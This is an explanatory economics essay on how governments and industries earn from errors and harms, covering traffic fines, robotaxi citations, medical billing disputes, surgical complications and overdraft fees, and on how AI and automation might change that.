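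Larger cities are collecting from cameras too. Washington, D.C., assessed $257.8 million in camera fines in 2025, the most per resident in a national study (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Tops Nation in Speed Camera Fines With $257.8 Million in Tickets*). The city will not receive all of it. Counties in Texas and New Mexico collected an average of 59% of what they assessed between 2012 and 2018, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Washington is also expanding its parking enforcement (Dil, 2026, *D.C. is expanding parking ticket enforcement. One lawmaker is fighting back*). Elsewhere, millions of drivers are encountering speed cameras for the first time (Rose, 2026, *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*). Many governments are therefore investing in equipment that earns money only when people speed, while some companies are building cars that should rarely do so.

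### What budget shortfalls do to policing

In 2010 the finance director of Ferguson, Missouri, wrote to the police chief about a shortfall in sales tax, warning that it would be hard to collect much more the following year unless ticket writing "ramps up significantly". The chief replied that new shift schedules would put more officers on the street. The department soon moved to 12-hour shifts, which make it harder for officers to get to know a neighbourhood. Federal investigators published the exchange in 2015, after a Ferguson officer shot and killed Michael Brown.

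Economists have found the same pattern in larger datasets beyond Ferguson. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) followed counties in North Carolina from 1990 to 2003 and found that police issued significantly more tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell. A 10% drop in revenue growth raised the growth rate of tickets by 6.4%. The study found no matching fall in tickets when revenue recovered, so a temporary shortfall may leave enforcement permanently higher. A later study of California counties between 2004 and 2015 found the same asymmetry.

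Bad economic years might also change how people drive. *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007) examined officers' decisions more directly, using records of speeding stops in Massachusetts, excluding Boston, in April and May 2001. Officers could issue either a fine or a warning with no consequences, and the records gave each driver's speed, so the study could compare similar offences. State law limited how fast a town could raise property tax unless its voters approved an exception. Towns kept half of each speeding fine.

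Drivers were 28% more likely to be fined in towns where voters had rejected a tax rise. State troopers, who do not work for the towns, were no more likely to issue fines where town finances were tight. If drivers in those towns were simply worse, the troopers should have fined more of them too. Local officers also fined 51% of the out-of-town drivers they stopped, compared with 30% of the locals. Some of that gap may reflect convenience, because drivers who live far away are less likely to contest the ticket and make the officer appear in court.

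Indiana cities that unexpectedly lost property tax revenue increased traffic enforcement only if they had their own municipal court, according to research reviewed by the Reason Foundation. A city with a court keeps 25% of the court-costs fee on a typical ticket, compared with 3% for a city without one, so it gains more from writing tickets. Officers gain nothing directly, according to LSE's *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (2023), so the pressure presumably reaches them through their superiors.

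Writing tickets takes time that officers could spend on other work. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) compared 5,935 cities in 2007 and 2012 by *clearance rate*, the share of crimes for which police identify a culprit. Among cities in the same county, each additional percentage point of revenue from fines was associated with a violent-crime clearance rate about 0.2 percentage points lower. The whole effect came from small cities, where the same officers write tickets and investigate assaults.

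Goldstein and colleagues also produced a much larger estimate. Cities with low clearance rates might rely on fines for some unrelated reason, so they looked only at the part of fine revenue that average commuting time could predict, on the theory that longer drives mean more traffic stops. By this method, each additional percentage point of revenue from fines lowered the violent-crime clearance rate by 6.1 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because it implies that a city that got 10% of its revenue from fines, instead of the average 2%, would solve 49 percentage points fewer of its violent crimes. Towns with long commutes probably differ in other ways that affect investigations, such as having fewer residents at home to witness crimes. The 0.2-point estimate is more plausible, though only weakly significant, and it still implies a real loss in a town that relies heavily on fines.

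These studies show that depending on fines changes how officials behave, but not that police want people to speed. Extra tickets may well slow drivers down. In the model in *Policing for Profit*, a study of towns in Saskatchewan, letting a town keep more of its fines leads officers to enforce the rules more strictly and drivers to behave better, so the number of tickets could rise or fall. A revenue motive can therefore help to reduce speeding while making policing worse in other ways. It becomes a perverse incentive, in the strict sense of rewarding the harm itself, only if officials pass up a measure that would prevent more offences than ticketing does.

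### What governments did when the money fell

The number of speed camera tickets in Chicago fell for three years in a row up to 2024. Drivers may have learned where the cameras were, though this can't be confirmed from the totals. In 2025 the city added 50 cameras, under a mayor who had campaigned against them. *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds* (Rossi, 2026), an analysis of city data for a free-market advocacy group, reports that tickets rose by nearly 26%, to about 653,000. Revenue rose only from $59.6 million to $64.2 million, well short of the $11.4 million increase projected by the city, which was trying to close a budget gap. Drivers may not yet have paid many of the newer tickets.

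Poulan, Georgia, lost revenue because the state changed what counted as an offence. In December 2009 the state transport department raised the speed limit on the highway through town from 45 to 55 miles per hour. Poulan had collected nearly $895,000 in fines over the previous year. The city attorney said the city opposed the change on safety grounds, and acknowledged that enforcement was a significant source of revenue. By 2014 fines had fallen to $492,000. The police chief had also heard complaints that officers were neglecting residential streets, and moved some of their time to community policing. The town did not find another source of income on the same scale, and nine years later fines were still about half of its revenue.

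After the events in Ferguson, legislators in Missouri reduced the share of a town's general operating revenue that could come from traffic fines. The limit fell from 30% to 20% in most of the state and to 12.5% in St. Louis County, which contains Ferguson, according to the Missouri Senate's *SB 5 Modifies distribution of traffic fines and court costs*. Towns must give anything they collect above the limit to local schools, according to a Missouri House of Representatives summary. In a Missouri Senate fiscal note (2015), Springfield expected to lose more than $250,000 a year because the bill would also stop it from making people appear in court, which it relied on to get them to pay.

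Twelve towns in St. Louis County sued, and in *City of Normandy v. Greitens* (2017) the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the lower limit because it targeted a single county. This left those towns under the 20% limit. The original rule counted only traffic fines, so a town near its limit could have replaced the lost revenue by fining residents for breaking other local ordinances. Legislators meanwhile passed a second law that counted those fines too, as the Show-Me Institute's *Making Sure Municipal Courts Are Not Tax Collectors* describes.

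A cap still lets a town keep every dollar below the limit. *Dismantling Policing for Profit*, a law review note on Missouri's reforms, proposes that towns send all their court revenue to a state education fund instead. Schools would then depend on money from bad driving, but the people who control enforcement would no longer profit from it.

Caps also need someone to enforce them. Oklahoma bars towns from raising more than half of their revenue from traffic enforcement, and Stringtown exceeded the limit repeatedly. The state has twice taken away the town's officers' power to write tickets on the highway, most recently in 2014, when the town disbanded its police force. Nobody gave Stringtown another source of funding, and after it re-formed the force, fines were back above 40% of its revenue by 2023.

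Long Beach, California, expects to collect $5 million a year from its new speed cameras and plans to spend it on designing safer streets, according to Donegan (2026), in *Long Beach expects its speed cameras to bring in $5 million*. If drivers slow down, the city will have less money for this work but also less need for it. Cutting spending would be harder if the fines paid for libraries, because the need for libraries doesn't fall when drivers slow down.

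### Tickets for cars without drivers

Driverless cars will reduce fine revenue mainly because they break fewer traffic laws. They still break some, and whether a government collects any money for these violations depends on whom the law treats as the driver.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn at a drink-driving checkpoint. They could not write a ticket because state law let them cite only a human driver for a moving violation, and the car had none. Since July 2026, under the state's Assembly Bill 1777, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice carries no fine itself. It is a report to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can use it when deciding whether to investigate a company or restrict its permit. In 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits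 of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival.

Other states send the company an ordinary citation. Arizona allows police to cite whoever operates a fully autonomous vehicle. Texas has treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law since 2017, and a 2025 law added a state authorisation that officials can suspend. Parking tickets are straightforward everywhere because they go to the vehicle's owner. San Francisco issued 589 to Waymo's cars in 2024.

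These rules affect how much revenue each offence produces. In California, a robotaxi that makes an illegal turn is not fined, so a city loses revenue from every trip that moves from a human driver to a robotaxi, even if the robotaxi drives no better. In Arizona, revenue falls only as much as the number of offences does. California's approach has two advantages, though. A company with thousands of cars might treat a few hundred dollars per offence as a running cost, but it cannot ignore a threat to its permit. Councils also won't come to rely on the notices for revenue, because they bring in none.

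### Lost fines and cheaper crashes

Governments also pay for crashes, for example through emergency services and public health insurance. The 2015 Brookings commentary *Autonomous vehicles will have tremendous impacts on government revenue* weighed this spending against the lost fines. Taxpayers bore about 7% of the cost of crashes, and ending crashes would save them an estimated $10 billion a year.

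The federal government paid four of those seven percentage points, and states and localities paid the other three. On that split, about $4.3 billion of the saving would go to states and localities. Local governments collected almost twice that amount in fines in 2022, but that total includes penalties unrelated to driving. Collecting fines is also expensive, and Pew Charitable Trusts reports that some counties spent more on collection than they received. Governing expected savings on enforcement to offset much of the lost ticket revenue in large cities. Governments as a whole would probably gain money or lose very little.

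Preventing speeding and the crashes it causes would save money for everyone except the towns that depend on fines. When a driver from another state crashes near Henderson, most of the public cost falls on other governments, while Henderson receives the fine for speeding.

Fines are a transfer, like the specialist's fee in the earlier billing example, so drivers keep whatever the town loses. Society is no poorer, and a prevented crash is a clear gain. The practical difficulty is finding someone else to pay. Henderson collected $16,182 in property tax in fiscal 2023 and would have to multiply that tax by more than ninety to replace all of its fines. The burden would be small if it were spread across the country. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a charge of roughly a quarter of a cent per mile would replace the revenue from all local fines. Oregon already charges volunteer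 drivers by the mile in place of fuel tax. The replacement share could therefore be close to 1 if a state is willing to collect the money and share it with towns that many people regard as speed traps.

### Tobacco taxes and settlement bonds

Governments have depended on revenue from smoking for much longer. As a harm declines, revenue from a tax is easier to maintain than revenue from a fine, because legislators can raise the tax rate as sales fall. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes reduces sales by about 4%. Suppose a pack costs $8, including $2 of tax, and the government adds another dollar. The price rises by 12.5% and sales fall by about 5%. For every 100 packs sold before the increase, about 95 are sold after it, and tax revenue rises from $200 to about $285. Revenue can keep rising for years while smoking declines, until there are too few smokers for higher rates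 to make up for the lost sales.

The states became more vulnerable to a decline in smoking when they settled with the large tobacco companies in 1998. The companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, in return for an end to lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The yearly payments fall when cigarette sales fall. Many states and counties then sold bonds that gave them cash at once and promised investors the future payments. Investors usually bear the loss if people give up smoking faster than was forecast when the bonds were sold, but a government that has already spent the cash has no more settlement money to collect.

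In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict that it had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes. The company warned that the bond might make it miss its next settlement payment to the states. More than thirty states, which a few years earlier had accused the company of harming their citizens, asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did.

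## Jobs and income that come from correcting errors

A government that loses revenue from fines or cigarette taxes can raise another tax, but when crashes fall, someone who repairs crashed cars has to find another job and perhaps learn another trade. Many people do work that depends on things going wrong, though few would describe it that way.

### Failure demand

In the mid-1980s the British management consultant John Seddon advised Dec Direct, a company that sold computer equipment by phone. Three days of listening to calls showed that about half concerned poor service, such as a wrong item or a bill the customer could not understand. Seddon (2009), in *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, uses the term *failure demand* for requests that customers make because an organisation did not do something, or did it wrongly. Its opposite, as Triarchy Press' *John Seddon* explains, is *value demand*, which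 means requests for what the service exists to provide. At Dec Direct, a call to order a computer would be value demand.

Seddon estimates that failure demand makes up 20 to 60% of customer demand in financial services, and as much as 80 or 90% of contacts with local councils and police forces. He gives no data for these figures, and he applies the term broadly, counting even a resident's report of a pothole if the council could have predicted it. Even a much lower share would mean that many people spend their working days dealing with other people's mistakes.

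Rewarding people for correcting failures can also lead to more failures. Seddon describes companies that awarded engineers points for each fault they fixed on power or phone lines. The engineers focused on earning points, and the lines developed more faults. When companies made each engineer responsible for the lines in one area, faults fell by about 40%. The points were a perverse incentive because they rewarded engineers for fixing faults they could have prevented.

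AI can eliminate a complaint handler's job in two ways. It can prevent the errors that lead to complaints, such as a warehouse sending the wrong computer. Or a chatbot can take the complaint, in which case the customer still has the wrong computer and still needs help. The handler loses the job either way, but only in the first case is it because the errors stopped.

Robotaxis take work from both taxi drivers and mechanics who repair crashed cars, but for different reasons. Taxi drivers lose work because passengers still need rides but get them from robotaxis instead. Mechanics lose work because there are fewer crashes, and would also lose it if human drivers became more careful. Only the mechanics' income is therefore a dependent benefit of crashes.

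### Businesses that live on crashes

*Economic Effects of Automated Vehicles* (Clements and Kockelman, 2017) estimates how much revenue American industries would gain or lose from self-driving cars. The table shows the four private industries that lose business when crashes become rarer.

| Industry | Revenue in question | Estimated loss | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision repair | Almost $30 billion | $27 billion | 90% fewer crashes |
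| Medical care for crash injuries | $23 billion | $20.7 billion | 90% fewer crashes |
| Car insurance | $180 billion | $108 billion | Market shrinks by 60% |
| Personal injury law | Not given | Up to $3.2 billion | Loss of injury claims from crashes |

Clements and Kockelman call their estimates "largely speculative", and some need adjusting. Adding up the losses would count some money twice, since insurers use premiums to pay for repairs, treatment and lawyers. The legal estimate of $3.2 billion is also hard to reproduce. The paper cites 5.5 million crashes, an average injury claim of $15,443 and lawyers' fees of 33 to 40%, which multiply to about $30 billion. The lower estimate fits these figures only if roughly one crash in ten leads to a claim.

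The repair estimate assumes that revenue falls in proportion to crashes. But the paper also cites a forecast by the accounting firm KPMG that the average cost of a collision could rise from $14,000 to $35,000 by 2040, because cars will contain more expensive technology. KPMG thought crashes could become 80% less frequent. One fifth as many crashes at two and a half times the cost would reduce repair shops' revenue by 50% instead of 80%. In the earlier formula, the yield of each crash would rise as the number of crashes fell.

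Losing income from crashes would hurt some of these businesses far more than others. Losing $20.7 billion would cut hospitals' revenue by about 2%, and their emergency staff could treat other patients, who often have to wait. Collision repair shops have no such queue of other work. They could customise car interiors or service robotaxis, which spend more hours on the road than private cars, but Clements and Kockelman expect many shops to close. *An analysis of possible socio-economic effects*, a study for the European Commission, also forecasts significant challenges for insurance and repair.

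About 76,000 American lawyers, or 6% of the profession, specialise in personal injury. They can take other kinds of injury cases, but car crashes account for about 35% of all civil trials.

### Disputed medical bills

American hospitals and doctors get most of their income by sending claims to insurers, which often refuse to pay at first. Staff then correct the claim or contest the refusal. Many treatments also need *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval before the patient receives care, and staff spend more time requesting it.

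Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion* puts a price on the disputes over claims. Premier, an alliance of hospitals that also sells billing software, surveyed members representing 280 hospitals about their claims in 2023. Insurers initially denied 15% of claims, and fighting each denial cost an average of $57.23. Premier applied these averages to all three billion claims that American insurers process in a year:

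3 billion × 0.15 × $57.23 ≈ $25.7 billion

Labour made up 90% of the cost, or about $23 billion. If each worker costs an employer $70,000 a year, that would pay for about 330,000 jobs.

The true cost is probably lower, because many claims are for simple office visits. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) cites an average cost of $25 for a doctor's practice to rework a denied claim, which would put the total for the same 450 million denials at about $11 billion. Still, most of this work corrects somebody's error. Insurers eventually paid about 69% of the claims they had denied, usually after three rounds of review lasting 45 to 60 days each.

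Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, measured the cost of billing problems using records of doctors' claims, denials and resubmissions. These problems cost doctors 18% of their revenue from Medicaid, compared with 4.7% from Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, and 2.4% from commercial insurers. The percentages include payments that doctors never collected, which don't provide anyone with work, so a high cost to doctors does not always mean many billing jobs.

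The hospital chain AdventHealth has advertised for a specialist to review and appeal denials across all its clinical services. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 doctors, 40% said they employed staff who worked only on prior authorization. Prior authorization requests took up an average of 13 hours of doctors' and staff time a week.

AI could shrink this workforce by checking claims for missing information before anyone sends them. By 2026, however, hospitals were using it to draft requests and appeals, and insurers were using it to review them. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by PHTI, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, describes the views of executives and officials who met in January 2026. They thought that AI might make prior authorization cheaper for individual organisations, but that it had not reduced costs for the system as a whole. It was too soon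 to tell whether even those organisations would save money after paying for the AI. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems send more and more messages about the same request. One healthcare provider said, "Bots don’t get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

AI can lower the cost of each round of a prior authorization request without lowering the total cost. By PHTI's figures, each round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. If AI halves the cost of a round but the two sides go through twice as many rounds, they still spend about $70, and both also have to pay for the software.

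Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* reports that the median share of claims insurers ultimately refused to pay rose from 2.5% in 2024 to 2.7% in 2025. In HFMA's *Denials Management*, a director at a billing company says hospitals are automating routine tasks and moving some staff to following up on claims. Roy and S K report that HCA, the largest listed American hospital chain, expects AI to save it about $400 million in 2026. Some of that will probably come from billing jobs, but the total also includes savings on doctors' paperwork.

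AI has also started a dispute over how hospitals describe their patients' illnesses. A more serious diagnosis usually brings a higher payment, and AI that listens to consultations can record conditions that a busy doctor would leave out. BCBSA, an association of insurers, blamed such tools for $942 million in extra spending over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). In another analysis, it found that hospitals were diagnosing more anaemia after childbirth without a matching rise in treatments such as blood transfusions. The companies that sell the tools say the tools correct years of incomplete records. The AHA, the hospitals' lobby group, points out in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are also getting older.

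Both sides could be partly right, since leaving out a real condition is also an error, and correcting it costs insurers money. PHTI reports that some insurers have responded by cutting payments across the board. These cuts may well lead to more appeals.

Deciding claims correctly the first time would reduce the work. In *Premier tells Congress to improve CMS to reduce costly denials and appeals* (Stephens, 2026), a Premier official described the first review of a claim as "rigid and prone to error". PHTI describes pilot systems that settle a request while the patient is still with the doctor. Appeals fell by 88% in one pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, but the company involved reported that result itself, and the pilot covered only a narrow range of requests. If such systems spread, billing staff could lose work much faster than they have so far.

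### Surgical complications

A hospital can also earn money from its own failures. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen et al., 2013) examined 34,256 operations at a group of 12 non-profit hospitals in the southern United States in 2010. In 1,820 of them (5.3%), the patient had at least one major complication, such as an infection.

A patient's *contribution margin* is the revenue from their treatment minus the costs that vary with it, such as drugs and supplies. It leaves out fixed costs like the building. The margin was $55,953 per privately insured patient with complications, compared with $16,936 per patient without. For Medicare patients, it was $3,629 with complications and $1,880 without. Complications reduced the margin on patients who had Medicaid or paid for themselves.

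Across all patients, the contribution margin (revenue minus variable costs) was $15,726 per patient with complications and $7,642 per patient without. After fixed costs, the hospitals lost $6,422 on each patient with complications and made $1,013 on each of the others. But preventing a complication doesn't remove fixed costs such as the building, so in the short term it could leave a hospital worse off. In Harvard Gazette's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit margins* (2013), Eappen says that the payment system "perversely penalized" hospitals for reducing harm.

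Patients with complications stay longer, so a hospital that prevents complications can offset lost income by filling the freed beds. If preventing one complication makes room for about one more ordinary surgical patient, the hospital earns 2 × $7,642 = $15,284 from the two patients, almost as much as from one patient with complications. A full hospital with a waiting list therefore loses little by preventing complications, while a half-empty one loses more. Some of the difference in revenue may also arise because patients who develop complications tend to be sicker beforehand.

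A hospital may hesitate to buy a system, AI or otherwise, that would reduce both complications and its income. This is a more plausible danger than surgeons harming patients for money, and the study contains no evidence that they do.

Medicare has since changed its payments to discourage this. In 2008 it had already stopped paying extra for certain preventable conditions. Since October 2014 it has also cut payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst records on infections and other harm acquired in hospital. In January 2026 it began making hundreds of hospitals responsible for the cost of five kinds of surgery until 30 days after the patient goes home, so a hospital pays for a complication instead of billing for it.

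These reforms apply mainly to Medicare patients, for whom the incentive was weakest. In the 2010 data, a complication added $1,749 to the hospital's margin on a Medicare patient, compared with $39,017 on a privately insured one. Most of the incentive would remain unless private insurers changed their contracts.

### Software flaws

AI that finds security flaws in software has so far increased correction work. Companies and volunteer projects often run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws that attackers could use. The volunteer project behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, started a bounty in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. People then began submitting AI-written reports, many of which described flaws that did not exist. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine, and the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg,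 ended the payments in January 2026.

The reports soon improved. By the spring of 2026 Stenberg was describing a flood of security reports, many of them very good, that took up hours of his day. Good reports took even more of the developers' time than worthless ones had, because each real flaw needs a repair.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports of flaws a year, of which 15 are genuine. If checking a report takes an hour and fixing a flaw takes ten, the work comes to 100 + 150 = 250 hours. With AI, the project might receive 400 reports, of which 100 are genuine. The work would then come to 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 hours, even though flaws have become easier to find.

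A software flaw that has been found remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the new version. This work may decline once developers have cleared the backlog of old flaws, or once AI can do most of the repairs safely, but it may keep growing if AI helps people write new software faster than anyone can check it. More work doesn't always mean more income. People who hunt for bounties earn less if AI makes flaws easy to find, and the developers who repair them are often unpaid volunteers.

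### The broken window

In 1850 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat told a story about a shopkeeper whose son breaks a window. The shopkeeper pays a glazier six francs to replace it, and onlookers remark that glaziers would have no work if nobody broke windows. Bastiat agreed that the glazier gains, but pointed out that the shopkeeper would otherwise have spent the money on something else, perhaps new shoes. The shopkeeper would then have had both a window and shoes, and the six francs would have gone to a shoemaker, whom people overlook because the sale never happened.

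Katherine Baicker and Amitabh Chandra made a similar argument about medicine in *The Health Care Jobs Fallacy* (2012). Politicians often praise hospitals for creating jobs, but patients and taxpayers pay for those jobs through higher premiums and taxes. Baicker and Chandra argued that a health system should employ only as many people as it needs to make patients healthier, and that any additional workers could do more good elsewhere. By this standard, the $23 billion of labour in Premier's estimate is a cost of the disputes, not a benefit. Clements and Kockelman likewise count an industry's lost revenue as a gain to society.

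This argument assumes that the glazier finds other work. In a recession the glazier may remain unemployed, and the shopkeeper may save the six francs instead of spending them. Society then still has the window, but it gains less than Bastiat supposed.

Even in good times, the person who loses the work may not share in the gain. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, found that Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the early 1980s still had losses averaging about 25% of their former earnings six years later. A claims specialist whose expertise is mostly in insurers' rules could face similar losses.

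The problem is worse when the lost jobs are all in one place. If a town's main employer is a claims-processing centre, better billing saves a little money for millions of people elsewhere, while the town loses wages and its shops lose customers. Businesses gain when people spend those savings, like the shoemaker in Bastiat's broken-window parable, but they are probably in other towns. The billing errors still aren't worth keeping, but an overall gain can hide serious losses, which is why some economists favour compensating the people who lose out.

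Reassuring examples from past automation apply less well to work that corrects errors. In Reason's *The People Fighting Technology That Could Save Thousands of Lives* (2026), the columnist Veronique de Rugy notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and still needed tellers. She also cites the economist David Autor's argument that automating one step of a process makes the remaining human steps more valuable. Both points depend on people still wanting the service. Cheaper repairs won't make people want more collisions, and a prevented crash leaves no steps for a mechanic to do.

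### Why drivers and unions oppose robotaxis

The strongest opposition to robotaxis comes from people whose jobs do not depend on crashes. According to figures De Rugy cites from Brian Chau, who runs a technology policy group, labour unions accounted for 78% of the organisations opposing automated vehicles and close to 70% of the money spent. Chau admits the measures are imperfect. Trial lawyers, who do earn money from crashes, have lobbied against legislation on automated vehicles for years but play a smaller part. Their association has said it wants to protect injured people's right to sue.

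More than four million Americans drive for a living. Luis Sepulveda, a state senator from the Bronx, has proposed a law that would require a human to drive every vehicle for hire in New York. In Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026), he told a hostile interviewer, John Stossel, that more than 100,000 people could lose their jobs "almost overnight", including many immigrants who drive taxis and Ubers in his district. He said that Waymo would make billions of dollars and should pay for the disruption. He also doubted that a human driver would be less safe than a machine, mentioned a child whom a Waymo car had hit in California, and said that many women feel safer with a driver.

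His claim about crashes conflicts with the evidence on Waymo's safety record, but his other reasons do not depend on it. A very safe robotaxi can still leave a driver without an income, and some passengers can reasonably prefer a driver's company, although others prefer to ride alone. If robotaxis replaced drivers over twenty years, many could retire or change jobs in their own time, but a driver who loses work this year still has to pay rent and a car loan.

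Drivers' income does not depend on crashes, so they can consistently support road safety. They could ask for better safety equipment in the cars they already drive. But such equipment has prevented far fewer crashes than robotaxis seem to. Clements and Kockelman cite a finding that cars with frontal crash prevention systems had 7 to 15% fewer property damage claims than similar cars without them. Keeping human drivers would therefore probably mean more injuries, at least with present equipment.

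### Skills that people keep by handling failures

Routine failures also give people practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered factories and other plants where machines did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Operators who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it, yet they need more skill than before because they take over when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

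Evidence from medicine supports part of this argument. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies but still performed others without it. In the examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

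The study compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in doctors' workload could explain some of the decline. It did not test whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice. It also examined a task that AI partly takes over, whereas an operator who clears small faults loses practice because the faults become rarer. The effect on skill could still be similar.

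Aviation has dealt for decades with the problem of maintaining skills that are rarely needed. Jet engines are now so reliable that many airline pilots never experience an engine failure in flight. They regularly practise for one in simulators, which replace the experience that unreliable engines once gave pilots. Airlines pay for this training because regulators require it. Doctors who use AI to look for adenomas are generally not required to practise without it.

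## Services kept cheap by other people's mistakes or surrender

Overdraft fees pay for many free bank accounts, and health insurers and courts can cope with their workload partly because most people who could appeal a decision or bring a claim never do. An AI assistant that prevents an overdraft or writes an appeal helps its user but also removes money or spare capacity that kept the service cheap for everyone else.

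### How overdraft fees pay for free accounts

Competition often fails to drive out hidden charges, even though an honest firm might be expected to win customers by exposing them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, a 2006 paper by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, presents a model that explains why. Firms in the model sell a basic product, such as a printer, and an expensive add-on, such as ink. Myopic customers ignore the price of the add-on when they choose a product. Sophisticated customers assume it will be high and go to some trouble to avoid paying it.

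A bank account works the same way. Suppose an account costs the bank $60 a year to run. One customer in four is careless and pays $240 a year in overdraft fees. The others avoid the fees by watching their balances, which takes $10 worth of their time. Fees bring in an average of 0.25 × $240 = $60 per customer, so the bank breaks even without charging for the account.

A rival bank could charge everyone $60, abolish overdraft fees, and advertise how much careless customers pay elsewhere. But a customer who understands the advertisement can do better by keeping the free account and watching the balance, which is $10 worth of trouble. The rival then pays for the advertising and gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". With these numbers, the rival can compete only if fewer than one customer in 24 is careless, because the subsidy to careful customers is then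 worth less than the $10 of trouble.

The curse does not stop an AI assistant from warning customers, because the assistant does not have to win their accounts. If assistants prevented four fifths of the overdrafts, fees would bring in only $12 per customer, and the bank would have to charge everyone $48 to collect the same total as before and break even. Careful customers would pay $48 more than before. Careless ones would pay an average of $96, including the remaining fees, instead of $240.

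Banks do not always make up for lost overdraft fees by raising other fees. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found in 2023 that banks' revenue from overdrafts and bounced payments had fallen by nearly half since 2019, mostly because banks had cut the fees. It found no matching rise in other account fees. But interest rates had risen steeply over the same period, and banks were earning more from deposits on which they paid little interest. That income may have replaced the overdraft fees. If so, savers who overlooked their low interest rates were covering part of what careless spenders used to pay.

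### Forgotten subscriptions and old mortgages

When a payment card expires, a subscriber has to enter the new card number or let the subscription lapse. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney used this in *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) to measure how many people were paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted. Cancellations at the ten services they studied rose sharply in the months when subscribers' cards were replaced, which would not happen if subscribers reconsidered every month.

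Einav and colleagues estimated that obstacles to cancelling roughly double, on average, the revenue sellers get from a given group of subscribers. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the increase at between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. They also found in that version that people who had taken cash advances on their cards were more inattentive, which suggests that less financially sophisticated customers pay more of the cost.

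Researchers can't easily tell from the card data whether people forgot about a subscription or found cancelling it too much trouble, so the 2025 paper models both. An assistant that finds and cancels unused subscriptions would help either group. Whether other subscribers would then pay more depends on where the money from unused subscriptions goes now. If competition has already turned all of it into lower prices, and the seller's costs stay the same when people leave, the price would have to double. If the seller keeps it as profit, shareholders would bear the loss. The revenue estimates don't show which case is closer to the truth.

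Mortgages give clearer evidence of who subsidises whom. The rate on a typical British mortgage starts at a discount and rises after a few years unless the borrower arranges a new deal. Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues (2024), in *Refinancing cross-subsidies in the mortgage market*, fitted a model to records of the UK mortgages outstanding in June 2015 and estimated that borrowers who stay on the higher rate give sizeable subsidies to those who switch promptly. These subsidies go from relatively poor households and areas to richer ones.

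A lender that needs to earn 5% on average, for example, might charge 4% to the half of its borrowers who switch and 6% to the half who don't. If software switched everybody on time, they would all pay about 5%. The borrowers who already switch would lose a discount they may not have known they had, and the others, who are poorer on average, would pay less.

Lenders can also respond by raising the rates they offer to new borrowers. *Refinancing Frictions, Mortgage Pricing and Redistribution*, another modelling study, finds that many policies that make refinancing more frequent have this effect, and that many people then can't get a mortgage. Someone who can barely afford a first home could therefore lose out when existing borrowers become more alert. Refinancing also takes work by lenders and lawyers, and that work produces nothing when a borrower refinances only to collect the subsidy. If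 AI made everybody refinance often, this waste could grow until lenders simplified their contracts.

### Savings left in low-interest accounts

A saver who leaves $10,000 in an account paying 1%, when an equally safe one pays 4%, gives up $300 a year. *Banking on Inattention* (Lu and Wu, 2026) uses a model to show how this inattention gives banks market power, and why savers receive only part of any rise in the central bank's interest rate. As much as a third of a bank's value to its shareholders has historically depended on its savings balances, according to *The End of Deposit Inertia?*, an article by Curinos, a company that advises banks.

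An AI agent with access to someone's accounts could move idle money to the best rate every day. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* expects such agents to shift income from banks to savers, and cites Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that opened in 2013. It let people move spare cash from a payment app they already used, and by 2017 they had moved $268 billion. The fund's manager then cut the maximum holding per person from 1 million yuan to 100,000.

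Curinos points out that people also predicted the end of deposit inertia when banks introduced one-click switching and online savings accounts with high rates, and that few customers left each time. Both companies sell services to worried banks, so both have a commercial interest in their forecasts. But the earlier innovations still required customers to notice a better rate and act on it, while an AI agent would need their permission only once.

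Savers would gain from such agents, and banks would have to pay more for deposits. They would probably recover some of the cost by charging more for loans and accounts. Banks can also make it harder for agents to operate. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, said it would charge the data companies that let outside apps read its customers' accounts. An agent that relies on those companies would become more expensive to run.

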